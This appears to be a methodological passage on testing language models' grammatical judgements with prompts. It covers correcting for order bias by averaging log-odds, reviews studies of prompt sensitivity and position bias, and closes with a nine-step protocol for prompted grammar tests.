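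A model's written answer shows which sentence it chose but not how strongly it preferred that sentence, which linguists need to know to correct for an order bias. One compromise is prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the answer for the model. Song and colleagues ended their prompts with "My answer is" and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" coming next. The prompted answers still agreed poorly with string probabilities, so a misread first token probably does not explain the disagreement.

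### Correcting for order

Suppose a researcher asks a model which is the better sentence, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" or the same sentence with "is". The model's preference in log-odds is:

log-odds = log P(label of the grammatical sentence) − log P(label of the other sentence)

Suppose the result is 1.5 when the grammatical sentence comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. The model has chosen whichever sentence came first, so its two answers contradict each other. If coming first adds a fixed amount to a sentence's log-odds and coming second subtracts the same amount, then:

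preference + order bias = 1.5

preference − order bias = −0.5

Adding the two lines and halving the result gives the preference, (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Subtracting them and halving gives the order bias, (1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.0.

| | Log-odds | Chance of choosing the grammatical sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentence first | 1.5 | 82 |
| Grammatical sentence second | −0.5 | 38 |
| After correction | 0.5 | 62 |

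The model slightly prefers the grammatical sentence, but its preference for the first position is twice as strong. Song et al. and Babarytskyi et al. both used this average.

The researcher should average the log-odds, not the percentages. The difference is small here, since 82% and 38% average 60%. But if the order bias were 5 instead of 1, the log-odds would be 5.5 and −4.5, and the percentages would be 99.6% and 1.1%, which average 50% and hide the preference of 0.5. Averaging right and wrong answers has the same weakness. *Explain-then-Process* averaged three trials, with the grammatical sentence first, second and in random order. A model with a strong enough preference for A would score about 100%, 0% and 50%, whatever it knew.

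The equations also show that a model chooses the same sentence in both orders only when its preference is stronger than its order bias. The Gemma 3 12B base model did this for only a few of the Ukrainian pairs, and it was right on all of them. Its preferences were strongest on those pairs, so its perfect score there is weak evidence of how accurate it is on the others.

The correction assumes that the bias is equally strong in both orders, but two measurements are too few to test this. They are also too few to distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A. A researcher could separate the two by also listing B before A, which would require four prompts per pair.

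### Whether newer models are steadier

Some of the sensitivity to prompts reported in early studies came from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 was scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared the written answers with the answer key, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different prompts also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92.

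But a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. People also marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each of several benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 prompts, but on GPQA Diamond, which is much harder, only 52% did. These changes matter more to a linguist than to someone comparing models, because a linguist often wants to know about one construction or even one sentence.

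In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on altered versions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the largest fall in accuracy for each kind of change, in points, averaged over the benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
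|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt every model, but they have no direct equivalent in a grammar test, because a typo in the test sentence would change what the test measures. Paraphrasing had little effect except on GPT-5, a result consistent with the findings of Hua and colleagues. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made some questions easier by standardising the language.

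They also divided the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across prompts

Suppose a model judges four sentences under ten prompts each. It judges two of them correctly under all ten prompts, the third under five and the fourth under none. The variance between sentences is 0.172 and the average variance within a sentence is 0.0625, so the prompts account for 27% of the total. In the actual tests, the prompts accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so these figures also include any random variation in the answers.

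GPT-5 was much steadier with its normal reasoning on a different test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, used 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with a plain question, 98.6% with detailed instructions to reason like an expert, and 98.6% when told to give only a letter. Shuffling the options changed only five of its answers from right to wrong or the reverse. But scores this close to 100% leave little room for variation. A 7-billion-parameter model's score also barely changed after shuffling, from 56.7% to 57.5%, even though 308 of its answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

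Order still affects recent models when the choice is close. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, the models chose the same position both times for between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). Random choices would give about 50%. Moderate order biases would explain the contrast with the law school test. An exam question has one right answer, which a strong model prefers by a wide margin, while two summaries may be almost equally good. Recent models should therefore be fairly consistent on a clear error such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" and less so on borderline sentences. GPT-4o's results on *ziji* fit this pattern, although it may have seen the natural sentences in training, since most came from literature.

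### Stable answers that measure the wrong thing

Repeating a question tests only one kind of reliability. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* found high consistency across five runs of the same prompt, but a model can give consistent answers and still choose by position. The Lapa 12B base model is an extreme case. Babarytskyi and colleagues read its answers from its probabilities, without random sampling, so asking again would have given the same letter every time. But the model also gave the same letter on practically every pair after they swapped the sentences. Its choices therefore revealed nothing about Ukrainian grammar, although the strength of its preferences did reveal something.

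Asking the same question several times does not correct consistent errors either. DeepSeek-R1's first answer was wrong on about 30 of Ku's questions, and taking the most common of five answers corrected only 9 of them.

Swapping the order of the sentences would not reveal every invalid answer. A model that relies on grammar books might choose "are" in every order and wording, regardless of which verb it tends to write.

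Unreliable prompts can also make two measures of the same knowledge disagree. If prompted preferences from two equivalent wordings correlate at *r*, random error limits their correlation with any other measure to the square root of *r*, which is 0.71 when *r* is 0.5. On the disputed pairs, Song and colleagues found no correlation above 0.25 between prompted preferences and those measured from string probabilities. For unreliability alone to explain this, two wordings would have to correlate at only about 0.06, which seems too low for questions that the models generally understood. Unreliability probably explains part of the disagreement, but not most of it.

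### A protocol for a prompted grammar test

1. Decide whether the test should measure knowledge of the standard language, agreement with ordinary speakers or the model's own preferences, and choose the answer key to match. Otherwise a correct answer may count as evidence for the wrong claim.
2. Include easy pairs, such as simple subject-verb agreement. A model that fails these has probably not understood the question, so its other failures reveal little about grammar. The models in the Ukrainian study averaged 95.1% on such pairs by string probability but only 83.8% when prompted.
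3. Present every pair in both orders, average the log-odds and report the order bias. This prevents a preference for one position from passing as grammatical knowledge or hiding it. If the model returns only text, ask several times in each order and report how often it chooses the same sentence in both.
4. Write at least four wordings before seeing any results, and report the scores for all of them. This prevents the researcher from choosing whichever wording happens to score best.
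5. Use several hundred pairs, so that chance differences do not look like effects of the prompt. One small model in Ku's study scored 53%, 60% and 70% with three prompts on 77 questions, but between 62% and 63% with all three on the larger set.
6. Draw several sets of demonstrations, shuffle each set and balance the answers in it. This guards against a lucky set and against a model that copies the most common answer.
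7. Repeat part of the test with different labels, such as 1 and 2 instead of A and B, in case the result depends on the labels. On ARC-Challenge, a change from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models, as Hua and colleagues report.
8. Supply the beginning of the answer, and compare the first token with the full text on a sample of items. This catches replies in which "A" is only the first word of a sentence.
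9. Compare the results with string probabilities or a probe if the model allows it. The earlier steps cannot detect an answer that stays the same in every version of the prompt but does not reflect the model's own preferences.
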